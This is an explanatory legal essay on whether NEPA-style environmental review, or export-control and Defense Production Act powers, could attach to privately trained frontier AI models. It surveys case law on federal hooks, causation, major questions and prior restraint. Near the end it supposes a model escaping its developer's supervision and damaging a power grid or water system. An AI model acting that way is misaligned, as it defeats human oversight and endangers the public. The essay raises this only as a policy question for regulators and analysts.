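# How government involvement could trigger review of privately developed frontier AI

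## What a federal hook is, and why private AI developers often have none

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) is a US law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. Congress passed it in 1969, and President Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970. An agency that wants to permit a mine or fund a highway may first have to publish the likely harms and the alternatives. NEPA is an obvious template for anyone who wants a similar study of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time.

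NEPA applies to things the federal government does, but a company that trains a model with its own money, on its own computers, may never ask the government for anything. In that case it has no federal hook (lawyers say "nexus"), meaning a federal decision, payment, permission or contract that the company needs or wants and to which a review could attach. Where a hook exists, the duty to undergo review arises at a particular moment, called the triggering event, such as a licence application or a contract award.

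### What NEPA requires

The Act mainly requires an agency to write a detailed statement of the effects before it takes a "major Federal action" that significantly affects "the quality of the human environment". A major federal action is, roughly, one under enough federal control and responsibility to count as the government's own.

What an agency must write depends on the effects it expects. Under the U.S. Code, an agency that foresees a significant effect must issue an environmental impact statement. An agency that foresees none, or cannot tell, prepares a shorter environmental assessment, which ends either in a "finding of no significant impact" or in a decision to write the full statement. Many routine actions need neither document because the agency has already placed them in a category of actions that normally have no significant effect. These "categorical exclusions" account for the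 vast majority of outcomes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025). Under the Act, an assessment should take no more than a year and 75 pages, and a full statement should generally take no more than two years and run to 150 to 300 pages, not counting appendices.

A full statement covers the proposal's reasonably foreseeable effects, its unavoidable harms, any irreversible commitment of federal resources, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing. *The U.S. Supreme Court Tames the NEPA Beast* (Wedeking, 2025) quotes statutory wording that also calls for an analysis of the negative environmental impacts of not going ahead. A faithful AI version of the statute would therefore have to count what people lose if a useful model is not released.

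Which alternatives a review must consider depends largely on who defines the project's purpose, since an alternative has to serve that purpose to count. *Major Cases Interpreting the National Environmental Policy Act*, a digest of court rulings, includes two contrasting cases. In 1972 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, told the Interior Department that its study of offshore oil leases had to discuss options outside the department's power, such as ending import quotas on oil. In 1991 the same court accepted a study of a cargo hub at Toledo's airport that compared only two options, approving the expansion and refusing it. A dissenting judge complained that the aviation regulator should have been more sceptical of a project's main beneficiary. If an AI project's stated purpose were to release one particular model by the spring, hardly any alternative would qualify.

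The lead agency must announce that it intends to prepare an impact statement and ask the public for comments on effects, alternatives and relevant information. It must also consult any federal agency with legal authority or special expertise over the effects, and make those agencies' comments public. It customarily publishes a draft too. The company behind a project may write the draft, but the lead agency is responsible for the content, which assumes it has enough expertise to catch a bad draft. Agencies generally reply to substantive comments before finishing the statement, but they don't have to change it.

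NEPA also does not require an agency to change its decision. The Supreme Court has said that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." An agency can accurately report that a project will do serious damage and still approve it. Courts do enforce the procedure. In *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), an early case about nuclear plant licences, the D.C. Circuit held that judges should reverse a decision if the agency had not considered the environment fully and in good faith, but "probably" could not reverse one on its merits. According to Behimer and Courchesne's *NEPA Without CEQ*, no challenge to the substance of an agency's decision has ever succeeded under the Act.

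NEPA review has become lighter and less uniform. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway meant to carry oil out of the Uinta Basin, the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on the scope of a study. It also held that an agency need not examine the effects of separate projects, which in that case were new drilling at one end of the line and refining at the other. A month earlier, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality had withdrawn the regulations governing NEPA reviews across the government since 1978. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program reports that agencies have begun to write their own rules instead. Anyone proposing "a NEPA for AI" in 2026 therefore has to specify which version of NEPA they mean.

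### A pipeline and a training run

In August 2025 Energy Transfer announced an interstate natural gas pipeline through Arizona, New Mexico and Texas, partly to serve the growth of data centres, where companies train and run AI models. The project is private and privately funded, but no company may build an interstate gas pipeline without a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which can refuse the certificate or attach conditions. This certificate is the federal hook. Granting it is a federal agency's decision, so NEPA applies, and the commission has to study the pipeline before it decides.

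Suppose a developer buys land from a private owner, fills a building with chips it owns, pays with its investors' money and trains a frontier model there. The county may have to approve the building and the state may regulate the power supply, but no federal statute requires permission for the training run itself. The developer therefore files no application for the run, and no federal agency has a proposal to study.

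Such a site can still need federal approval. Large data centres typically need some mix of federal, state and local environmental authorisations, according to a LexBlog post on their permitting, and the mix varies with the site and the design. Building on federal land, for instance, generally requires the consent of the agency that manages it. But the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) finds that individual data centres typically fall under state and local siting authority, and that no single federal requirement applies to all of them. On-site gas turbines may need an air permit, a common federal requirement, but this does not trigger NEPA review. Congress has declared that no action under the Clean Air Act counts as a major federal action for NEPA, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service overview.

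Even if a permit for a data centre triggers NEPA review, the review will cover land, water and emissions. A developer can also train its next model in an existing data centre, in which case there may be no construction to permit.

Congress deliberately left private decisions out of NEPA. Ellis and Smith (1988), in *The Limits of Federal Environmental Responsibility and Control*, infer two reasons. First, Congress soon passed other statutes that set standards for private industry, specific enough for companies to plan around without a federal official reviewing each choice. Second, an open-ended weighing of all effects and alternatives suits a central government better than thousands of firms in a market. Ellis and Smith were practising lawyers who had argued one of the leading cases and favoured a narrow reading of the Act, but the history supports them. The comparison with AI fails on the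 first reason, because Congress has passed no set of standards for frontier models comparable to the Clean Water Act and similar statutes, which covered much of what NEPA left out.

### Two questions that people confuse

NEPA itself could apply to a frontier model only if an agency took a major federal action over which it had some discretion, and that action affected the environment. The environmental requirement is harder to meet than it looks. In *Douglas County v. Babbitt* (1995), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that NEPA does not cover federal actions that do not alter the natural physical environment. The Tenth Circuit declined to follow that ruling a year later, but it pointed to physical consequences, including flood control work that would have to stop.

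When NEPA applies to an AI project at all, it mostly applies to the power plant. Its review can easily cover the electricity and water that a training run consumes, but it is poorly suited to the dangers that worry people most about frontier models. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, the harm would depend on the free choices of several people, and after *Seven County* an agency could probably leave it out of the study with little risk of reversal.

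Separately, Congress or an agency might be able to attach a NEPA-style review to some other federal decision. Such a review would borrow NEPA's method, which is a written study of risks and alternatives, then comment, then a decision. Its legal force would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from procurement law, export control law or a new statute. Its designers could choose which risks to cover, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the system. They could also require the developer to compare full release with delayed release, or with access for a small group of vetted users. But they could not rely on NEPA for the power to impose any of these requirements. Ellis and Smith quote the D.C. Circuit's 1987 ruling that NEPA "does not work a broadening of the agency's substantive powers."

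Mixing up the two questions can lead people to overestimate NEPA's reach or overlook the government's other ways of requiring a study. A defence contract with an AI company does not necessarily bring the company's models under NEPA. Even when NEPA cannot apply to a privately trained model, the government might still refuse to buy the model, or to license its export, until it has read a study.

The second route also leaves open whether review should be purely procedural, as it is under NEPA. A purely procedural review would let an agency discover a grave risk, publish it and proceed. That may be tolerable when the agency is a customer and can decline to buy. But it would be odd for a licensing body to pay for a study and then give the result no weight, so its underlying authority would need to include the power to refuse a license.

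### What existing law can supply

The fullest survey of the available powers is *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked whether the executive branch could use existing laws to build a complete regime, which they define as one that would track and license the hardware for making frontier systems, track and license the creation of those systems, and license their dissemination. They conclude that this would almost certainly need new legislation, and add that a licensing programme for a transformative technology should not normally be created without Congress.

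Bullock and colleagues' long answer is that parts of it could rest on existing powers. They rank as most promising the export control regulations and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct contracts and gather information from industry for national defence. Next come emergency powers over international commerce, conditions on federal money, and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission. Lower on the list are remote candidates such as the Atomic Energy Act and a 1934 provision on closing radio stations in an emergency. They deliberately made the list broad and say that some of the powers are unlikely to be used, so its length doesn't show how much the government can do.

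They were writing in July 2024, when an executive order by President Biden already used two of the powers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. They also expected new uses of export controls in the near future. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. It showed that an old power could be used to cut off access to a finished private model within a day, without anything resembling NEPA's public process. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public learned of the order from Anthropic.

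### Five questions for judging a hook

A hook can look strong and still not cover any of the developers who matter. It can be judged by whom it covers, whether the agency has discretion to refuse, when in a model's life it applies, what a developer loses by avoiding it, and whether it would survive in court. The pipeline certificate does well on all five criteria, so it is a useful standard.

Reach comes first because the hooks vary so much in whom they cover. The certificate requirement covers everyone who wants to build an interstate gas line, a condition on a research grant covers only those who take the grant, and a letter to one company covers only that company. A hook that misses two of the five leading developers may still be worth having, but the government will not learn from it what those two are building.

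Discretion matters because a study is of little use to an official who must approve the action regardless of the findings. NEPA exempts an action if the agency has no discretion to consider environmental factors. *Flint Ridge* (1976) involved land developers who had to file disclosure statements with the federal housing department. A statement took effect automatically on the thirtieth day unless it was incomplete or inaccurate. The Supreme Court held that the department did not have to write an impact statement, because it had no power to delay a disclosure statement's effective date to write one. A register of frontier models would have the same weakness if developers only had to file details about them. It would give the government information, perhaps quite good information, but no opportunity to withhold consent.

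Bullock and colleagues' memo distinguishes between hardware, creation and dissemination, which are useful stages for comparing when a review could happen. A review at the hardware stage comes before the model exists, when nobody knows much about what it will be able to do. Reviewers who step in before release have a finished model to test, but by then the developer has spent the money, its staff may be using the model internally, and the model could be stolen. The judges in *Calvert Cliffs* faced a similar trade-off with half-built reactors. They preferred delay while protection was still possible to delay at a stage when "corrective action may be so costly as to be impossible."

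As Bullock and colleagues point out, an AI developer can avoid a funding condition by forgoing the money. A pipeline company, by contrast, has to give up the pipeline to avoid federal review. The developer's choice depends on how much it values the federal benefit and how much delay, disclosure and risk of refusal it expects from the review. The benefit may be nearly indispensable to a university laboratory that depends on federal computing time, but small to a company with large private revenues. This also creates a selection problem, because a developer with reason to fear the findings has more reason than others to decline the benefit.

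Survival in court is the hardest of the five to judge in advance. Bullock and colleagues decline to give odds for any of the powers they discuss because, they say, the outcome would depend too heavily on how the government used them. Outsiders could sue, claiming that an agency had done a required study badly. If courts treated the study as they treat NEPA reviews, they would give the agency considerable deference. A developer could also sue, claiming that the agency had no power to demand the study, and the deference in *Seven County* would not help the agency against that claim. The order to Anthropic raises this second kind of dispute. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear, while an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether giving someone access to a model is an "export".

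## When federal involvement makes a private project subject to NEPA

The first step in deciding whether NEPA covers a private AI project is to consult a definition that Congress added to the Act in June 2023. The U.S. Code defines a major federal action as one that the agency carrying it out "determines is subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility." Duncan and Fewell's *NEPA Scope of Analysis in the Federal Permitting Context* quotes the older White House regulations, which used the same phrase without the word "substantial". Congress therefore raised the threshold and had the agency decide first whether an action meets it.

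Congress also listed actions that don't count. The exclusion that matters most to a private developer covers a "non-Federal action" with no or minimal federal funding, or with no or minimal federal involvement where an agency cannot control the outcome. The definition gives no figure for "minimal". Another exclusion covers loans, loan guarantees and other financial help if the agency lacks sufficient control over the recipient's use of the money or the effect of the action. Enforcement actions, decisions that leave the agency no discretion, and decisions whose effects fall entirely outside the United States are excluded too. Two narrower exclusions concern general revenue sharing and certain guarantees for small-business loans.

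The government could sue an AI company for deceiving its customers, or guarantee a loan for its data centre without supervising the spending, and neither step would require NEPA review. It is less clear whether a decision about sending a model abroad would require review, because the exclusion for foreign effects applies only if all the effects are foreign, and someone overseas could use the model against targets inside the United States.

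The funding exclusion probably doesn't exempt a project that is built entirely with private money but needs a federal permit, because the agency's decision to grant the permit is a federal action no matter who pays for the project. Because the exclusion's two halves are alternatives, a developer's lawyer might argue that private funding alone is enough. That reading would exempt nearly every private mine and pipeline from review. In *Seven County*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) assumed that a federal board had to study a railway before approving it, and wrote that its analysis also applied to the Act as amended in 2023.

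A plaintiff must sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agencies, to enforce NEPA in court. In *Big Bend Conservation Alliance v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Judge Katsas (2018) explained that this statute allows review only of a final action by a federal agency. A plaintiff therefore needs a final federal decision to challenge and can't sue a developer merely for training a model without an environmental study.

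The plaintiff must also show a personal injury. In *White Tanks Concerned Citizens, Inc. v. Strock* (2009), Judge Schroeder accepted a suit by a group whose members hiked and rode horses in a stretch of desert where developers planned to build. People who live beside a data centre could make a similar claim. Someone who fears that a stranger will misuse a model has no such tie to a place, so a court might never consider whether the agency should have studied the danger.

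### Small federal parts of large projects

Most hard cases involve a private or state project with one small federal part, usually a permit. Lawyers call this the "small federal handle" problem. The agency clearly has to study the part it approves, and the dispute is over whether it must also study the rest.

In the late 1980s Maryland planned a 27-mile light rail line through Baltimore for an estimated $290 million, and hoped the federal government would pay $40 million of it. State officials then realised that taking the money would require a NEPA review, which would delay construction. They withdrew the request and began building a shorter, 22.5-mile line with state and local funds. The federal government was still involved through a grant of about $2.5 million to study possible extensions and an Army Corps of Engineers permit to disturb up to 3.58 acres of wetlands.

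Opponents of the line sued and lost. Chief Judge Wald (1990), in *Robert Macht v. Samuel K. Skinner, Secretary, Department of Transportation*, held that the study grant did not commit the federal government to anything, because nobody could decide whether to build the extensions until the studies were done. The Corps permit was not enough either, because the Corps had discretion over only a negligible portion of the line. She did not decide what would happen if the government later paid for the extensions, including whether a review would then have to cover the line already built.

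Maryland avoided the review by giving up about 14 per cent of its original budget, and the court did not treat that choice as an evasion. An AI company could do the same.

Wald did accept that a federal agency could become so involved in someone else's project that a court might halt the whole project until the agency had complied with NEPA. She cited a 1976 Ninth Circuit ruling that stopped construction of an ALCOA plant because the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, had contracted to build a transmission line to the plant and supply its power. A data centre that depends on a federal power contract would resemble that plant. But the D.C. Circuit, where Wald sat, has since abandoned "federalization", the legal theory behind such rulings.

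The court confirmed this in *Big Bend*. The company Trans-Pecos wanted to carry natural gas across Texas to Mexico. Texas regulated the 148-mile pipeline that made up most of the route. Only the last 1,093 feet, running to the border, needed approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The commission studied only that section, less than 0.2 per cent of the route, and found no significant impact. A local group argued that it should have studied the whole pipeline.

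The group relied partly on a regulation that required agencies to study "connected actions" together. Katsas answered that this rule stopped the government from splitting up its own decisions to make each look small. In an earlier case, the commission had broken the rule by reviewing one interstate pipeline as four separate projects, when all four needed its approval. The Texas pipeline needed no federal approval, so there was no second federal decision to connect to the first, even though the two parts would work as one system.

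The group also argued that the border approval had federalized the pipeline. Wald had called that theory "sound" in 1990 but declined to apply it. Katsas wrote that a 2007 ruling had ended it, because courts can review only final actions by federal agencies. He also rejected a test based on whether the company would have built the pipeline without the approval.

*Big Bend* is a serious obstacle to using a narrow federal permission to bring a whole AI project under NEPA review. A company might, for example, need a federal licence to offer its model to customers abroad. On Katsas's reasoning, the agency would study the foreign offering but not the training run, even if the company trained the model mainly to sell it abroad.

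### When the permit is indispensable

The Army Corps permits have produced disagreement. The Clean Water Act requires a permit from the Corps to put dredged or fill material into federally protected waters, which often run through much larger private sites. In 1988 the Corps adopted a regulation limiting its NEPA study to the specific activity that needs a permit and any other parts of the project over which it has "sufficient control and responsibility". It wanted to prevent a situation in which "the Federal tail wags the non-Federal dog," as quoted by Duncan and Fewell.

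*White Tanks* concerned Festival Ranch, a planned community for about 60,000 people on 10,105 acres of desert west of Phoenix. The developers needed a Corps permit to fill 26.8 acres of washes, stream beds that carry water only some of the time. The Corps studied only the washes and a narrow band of land next to them. A trial judge upheld that choice, but the Ninth Circuit reversed her ruling in 2009 and ordered the Corps to study the entire development.

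Schroeder placed the case between two earlier ones. In the first, a developer could build most of its project without touching the wetlands, and kept building while the permit was in dispute. In the second, washes ran through the whole site "like capillaries through tissue", so nobody could build anything there without a permit. Festival Ranch was closer to the second, largely because the developers had admitted in their own application that without the permit they would have to abandon the master plan and build isolated "pods".

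The size of the federal part therefore mattered very little. In the earlier wetlands case, protected waters made up 2.6 per cent of the site and the court upheld the narrow study. The Festival Ranch developers would have filled less than 0.3 per cent of their site, yet the Corps had to study the whole development. If a court applied the same reasoning to AI, it would look for evidence that the developer could not carry out its plan without the federal permission. The company's own statements to the agency, or perhaps to investors, could be that evidence.

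The Fourth Circuit had reached the opposite result two months earlier. *Ohio Valley v. Aracoma Coal Co* (2009) concerned surface coal mines in West Virginia that dispose of excess earth by filling valleys with it. A company can't safely fill a valley while leaving a gap around the stream at the bottom, so it needs a Corps permit for the stream. The Corps called this permit a "small but necessary" part of the project. The court still let the Corps confine its study to the stream and its banks. West Virginia's environmental agency regulated the rest of the fill under a federal mining statute, and a full federal study would have duplicated its work.

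The Ninth Circuit looked mainly at whether the project could go ahead without the permit, while the Fourth Circuit cared more about who had legal authority over the rest of the project. The Fourth Circuit thought its mining ruling was compatible with the earlier Ninth Circuit case about washes, because that case involved no overlapping state and federal schemes. But it also accepted that the mining permit was indispensable and held that this did not give the Corps control over the fill, whereas the same fact was decisive in *White Tanks*.

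The difference could matter for AI, because there is no federal licensing scheme for frontier models that a NEPA review would duplicate. But a later mining case makes it hard to argue that the Fourth Circuit's reasoning is therefore irrelevant. Environmental groups had sent the Corps studies linking coal mining to higher rates of lung cancer and of chronic heart, lung and kidney disease, and the Corps declined to consider them. In *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition, Inc. v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, Judge Duncan (2016) upheld the refusal because the Corps could authorise the filling of streams but not the mining. She added that the result would be the same even if no other agency had considered the health effects. On that view, an agency that issues a minor permit does not have to study a model's dangers just because nobody else is studying them.

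All of these rulings need to be read with care in 2026. The White House withdrew the connected-actions rule in *Big Bend*, along with other regulations, in 2025, so two agencies could now draw the boundary around a project differently. Before relying on a case about the older text, a lawyer would need to read the current procedures of the agency whose involvement could trigger review, even if that agency is the Corps. The central holding of *Big Bend* is more secure because the requirement for a final federal action comes from a statute.

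### How closely the agency must cause the harm

NEPA does not cover every effect of a major federal action. Before 2023, the agency had to describe "the environmental impact of the proposed action". The current U.S. Code text refers to the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the proposed agency action". This makes foreseeability an explicit requirement, but the Supreme Court had already applied a stricter requirement for forty years.

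After a serious accident at one reactor of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor next to it. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously held that regulators did not have to consider psychological harm to local residents before allowing the restart.

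In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy*, the U.S. Supreme Court read NEPA as protecting the physical environment. Congress had spoken broadly of human health and welfare, but it chose to pursue them by protecting land, air and water. Agencies must consider an effect only if it has a reasonably close causal relationship to a change in the physical environment. They do not have to evaluate the effects of "risk, qua risk", meaning the effects of living under a danger that has not materialised.

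*Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) added a limit based on the agency's power. The president had decided to lift a moratorium on trucks from Mexico, and opponents wanted a federal agency to study the environmental effects of letting the trucks in. The agency had no power to overrule the president, so the Supreme Court held that the agency's action was not the legal cause of those effects. As *Ohio Valley v. Aracoma Coal Co* recounts it, it was not enough that the effects would not have happened without the agency's action. Schroeder distinguished the case in *White Tanks* because the Corps could stop the development by refusing the permit.

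In *Seven County*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered which effects an agency must review when they follow from a project but occur elsewhere. An agency may have to consider some indirect effects, such as polluted water that flows downstream and harms fish, or emissions that predictably drift into another area. It does not have to consider the effects of a separate project that the first one makes more likely, such as a housing development that might someday be built near a new highway, because the separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation". The oil wells and refineries in the case were also outside the authority of the board reviewing the railway, and third parties would decide whether to build them.

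All eight justices who took part agreed that the lower court had gone too far, although three joined a separate opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Legal Planet's *A critical analysis of the Seven Counties opinion* (2025) calls the main opinion "remarkably atextual" and driven by policy, but notes one potentially significant exception, which is that the Court accepted that projects could be so interrelated, and so close in time and place, that they amount to a single project within the agency's authority.

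*Seven County* probably makes a ruling like *White Tanks* harder to obtain. The Ninth Circuit overruled the Corps on how much of a development to study, but the Supreme Court has now told judges to accept any reasonable limit an agency sets on its study. The cases differ, since Festival Ranch was one development rather than a railway and a distant refinery. Still, an agency that chose a narrow study today would have a much stronger defence than the Corps had. Even if a court found the study inadequate, it would not necessarily cancel the approval without reason to think a fuller study might have changed the agency's decision.

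### Are misuse and loss of control environmental effects?

Suppose that Congress required a federal licence to release any frontier model, let an agency refuse a licence because of the model's dangers, and did not mention NEPA. In practice, Congress would probably write a special review into such a law. The agency would clearly control the release, so the small-handle cases would not apply. Whether NEPA required a review would then depend on whether the harms that people fear from the model are effects on the physical environment.

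Under *Metropolitan Edison*, NEPA does not cover harms that occur without a change to land, air or water. This excludes fraud against pensioners committed with a model's help, job losses among translators, and public anxiety about AI. Physical harms are stronger candidates. For example, someone could use a model to design a pathogen that then spreads through people or livestock, or to attack the controls of a chemical plant and cause a spill.

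The best argument for including these harms begins with the fact that an epidemic or a chemical spill is a physical event. Residents near Three Mile Island complained about the distress of living beside a risk, whereas this review would examine the damage if the risk materialised. *Seven County* allows for effects that appear later and far away. The harm may also be foreseeable in the ordinary sense, particularly if the developer's own tests show that the model gives real help in making a pathogen. Finally, the agency in this example could prevent the harm by refusing the licence, which the agencies in *Public Citizen* and *Seven County* could not do.

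The argument against review is that the agency approves only the release of a model, which makes information and software available but does not itself change the physical environment. To cause harm, a person would still have to decide to commit a crime, obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and release the result. A court could call that person's work a separate project, like the oil wells in *Seven County*, and a criminal's choice seems an even clearer break in the causal chain than an oil company's. The licence also creates only a probability of harm, so an opponent would cite the Court's refusal to make agencies study risk as such.

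Whether misuse counts in the review depends largely on why the separate projects in *Seven County* did not. The Court mentioned both that third parties would start them and that the board had no authority over them. Both facts favoured excluding the projects in that case, but here they support opposite conclusions. If the agency's authority matters more, misuse could count whenever Congress has told the agency to guard against it, but if the third party's free choice matters more, misuse falls outside the review whatever the licence says.

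Courts have disagreed about whether regulators must consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a nuclear site, a close analogue to AI misuse. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that nuclear regulators could not categorically refuse to consider the effects of an attack on a store of spent fuel. In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009), the Third Circuit held that an attack was too remote from renewing a reactor's licence to require review, partly because the harm would depend on a criminal act. The Third Circuit's view fits better with *Seven County* and would probably prevail for AI misuse too. The case for review is also weaker for AI in one respect, since a nuclear site physically contains the material that an attack would release.

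The causal argument for review is stronger for loss of control than for misuse, because loss of control doesn't require a criminal. If a model escaped its developer's supervision and damaged a power grid or a water system, no one outside the company would have chosen that result. The closest comparison is an accident at a licensed facility, such as a dam failure. Foreseeability is the weak point in the argument, because experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophic loss of control is and how it would cause physical damage. An agency could decide that the scenario was too speculative to study, and judges defer most to agencies on predictions of this kind.

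The regulatory changes of 2025 also weakened this argument. The withdrawn White House regulations had treated catastrophic effects as reasonably foreseeable even if unlikely, provided credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. That wording would have suited a review of loss of control very well. Without it, an advocate has to find similar language in the agency's own procedures or argue from the statute alone.

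A court would defer to the agency on only part of the question. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished between the meaning of the statute, which judges decide for themselves, and the many factual choices that go into a study. Judges would mostly decide for themselves whether a harm caused by a criminal can ever be an "environmental effect", but it is mostly a factual question whether a particular model makes a pathogen attack likely enough to deserve several pages. An agency that left misuse out of its study could defend itself on either ground, so a challenger would have to win on both.

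Studying these dangers voluntarily would be much easier for an agency. The railway board in *Seven County* estimated how many oil wells might follow from the new line, although the Act did not require it to, and the justices did not object. But refusing a project because of what the agency found would be riskier. The Court noted that a company can challenge an agency's rejection of its project, including by arguing that the agency's governing statute did not allow it to weigh environmental consequences at all.

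## Legal limits on any review the executive creates by itself

A developer could object that the agency's statute does not allow it to review the developer's AI model. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power. A president who wants to review frontier models without new legislation therefore needs authority under an existing law, and most of the laws that might apply are older than the technology. The First Amendment also limits review if releasing a model counts as speech.

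### Reading a new power into an old statute

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that it could cut carbon emissions from power plants through a nationwide shift away from coal. Under the Clean Air Act, the agency sets limits that reflect the "best system of emission reduction", and it had read those words to cover such a shift. The Court applied the "major questions" doctrine, which requires more than a plausible reading of vague words when the executive claims a power of great economic and political significance. The government must show that Congress clearly authorised that power.

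The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), when it struck down tariffs President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That 1977 law lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. Chief Justice Roberts found it telling that no earlier president had used it for tariffs in half a century. He was also sceptical because so much money was at stake. The government had valued trade agreements reached because of the tariffs at up to $15 trillion, whereas an earlier major questions case concerned $430 billion of student debt.

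Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains. Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, and the remaining three dissented. A lawyer challenging an AI review would therefore want to argue both that such a large power can't be inferred from vague wording and that the wording doesn't cover it anyway.

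One section of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and President Biden's administration used the Act to make developers report their safety tests. A later president might order every developer to submit a study of its next frontier model and wait for approval before releasing it. The text gives some support for requiring the study. Bullock and colleagues thought the main public arguments against Biden's use of the Act were legally dubious, although they noted that earlier surveys had been snapshots of an industry rather than a permanent reporting duty. The text gives almost no support for requiring developers to wait, because the power to obtain information doesn't include the power to forbid a release.

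Ball and Frazier (2026) are more sceptical in *Kicking the Tires*, doubting that the Act lets the government demand even access to a model for testing. They also expect courts to reject mandatory vetting based on the emergency powers law or the Communications Act of 1934. They recommend voluntary testing instead.

The government's best answer to the major questions objection is that reviewing a few companies for a few weeks is a much smaller step than remaking the electricity supply. That answer is reasonable if the review has a fixed deadline and covers a short list of risks. It is much weaker if officials can hold back any model for as long as they like, because Roberts considered the breadth of the power claimed as well as its effects so far. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, already describes the administration's 2026 arrangements as "de facto licensing" without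 explicit statutory authority, and a challenger would describe them similarly.

A funding condition can raise the same objection. Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* reports one critic's argument that the administration can't use a broadband grant programme to influence AI regulation, because the programme's statute is about connecting homes and never mentions AI. An agency that wants to make model review a condition of its grants would need to tie the review more closely to the purpose of the funding.

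The government could also reply that courts should read statutes on national security and foreign commerce generously. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by two other justices, took a similar view in his dissent from the tariff ruling. According to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), he objected that the majority had extended the major questions doctrine into foreign affairs. Roberts declined to exempt tariffs from the doctrine, mainly because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. He expressly left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign affairs.

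That gap could help the government defend a review attached to an export licence. Three justices already favour an exception, and Roberts's reasoning about tariffs doesn't apply straightforwardly to export controls. But this defence is weaker when an American company offers a model to American customers. Calling the situation an emergency wouldn't help much either, because Roberts also rejected an exception for emergency statutes.

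### Who decides what the statute means

A review that is too small to raise a major question still has to fit the words of the statute that authorizes it. For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it for a long time.

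This change matters for the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, which treated a foreign person's access to Anthropic's models as an export. A court might once have asked only whether that was a reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Today it would look for the best reading, and the department's earlier positions would count against the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in 2016 the department said "potential access" to technology is not a release of it. The department had also classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

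The department could answer that it is interpreting its own regulations, which *Loper Bright* did not address. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts may still defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rule. But the reading must reflect the agency's considered judgment and not take companies by surprise, so courts are unlikely to defer to one announced in a sudden, confidential letter.

The government would be in a stronger position if the dispute were about whether a model is dangerous. Congress can give an agency discretion to decide whether a transaction threatens national security, and under *Loper Bright* judges must respect that delegation. So a judge would decide independently whether a model's answer to a foreign customer is an export, but would be very reluctant to second-guess an official who thinks the model could help a hostile intelligence service.

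### Prior restraint and the encryption cases

A prior restraint is an order or rule that stops speech before it happens rather than punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would harm national security. If releasing a model is speech, a rule requiring official approval before release faces the same presumption.

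The presumption does not rule out every licensing system. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed period and then either grant the licence or go to court to justify the ban. A model review with no deadline and no prompt judicial review would not meet these requirements.

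In the 1990s, government restrictions on exporting encryption programs raised the question of whether software is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both. He sued, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the First Amendment protected the source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel also found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion.

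*Bernstein* is not binding law, though it is famous for establishing that "code is speech". Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and that the government settled before they could rule. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is firmer authority. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website, and the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not decide whether the encryption export rules were unconstitutional, because the government had since changed them.

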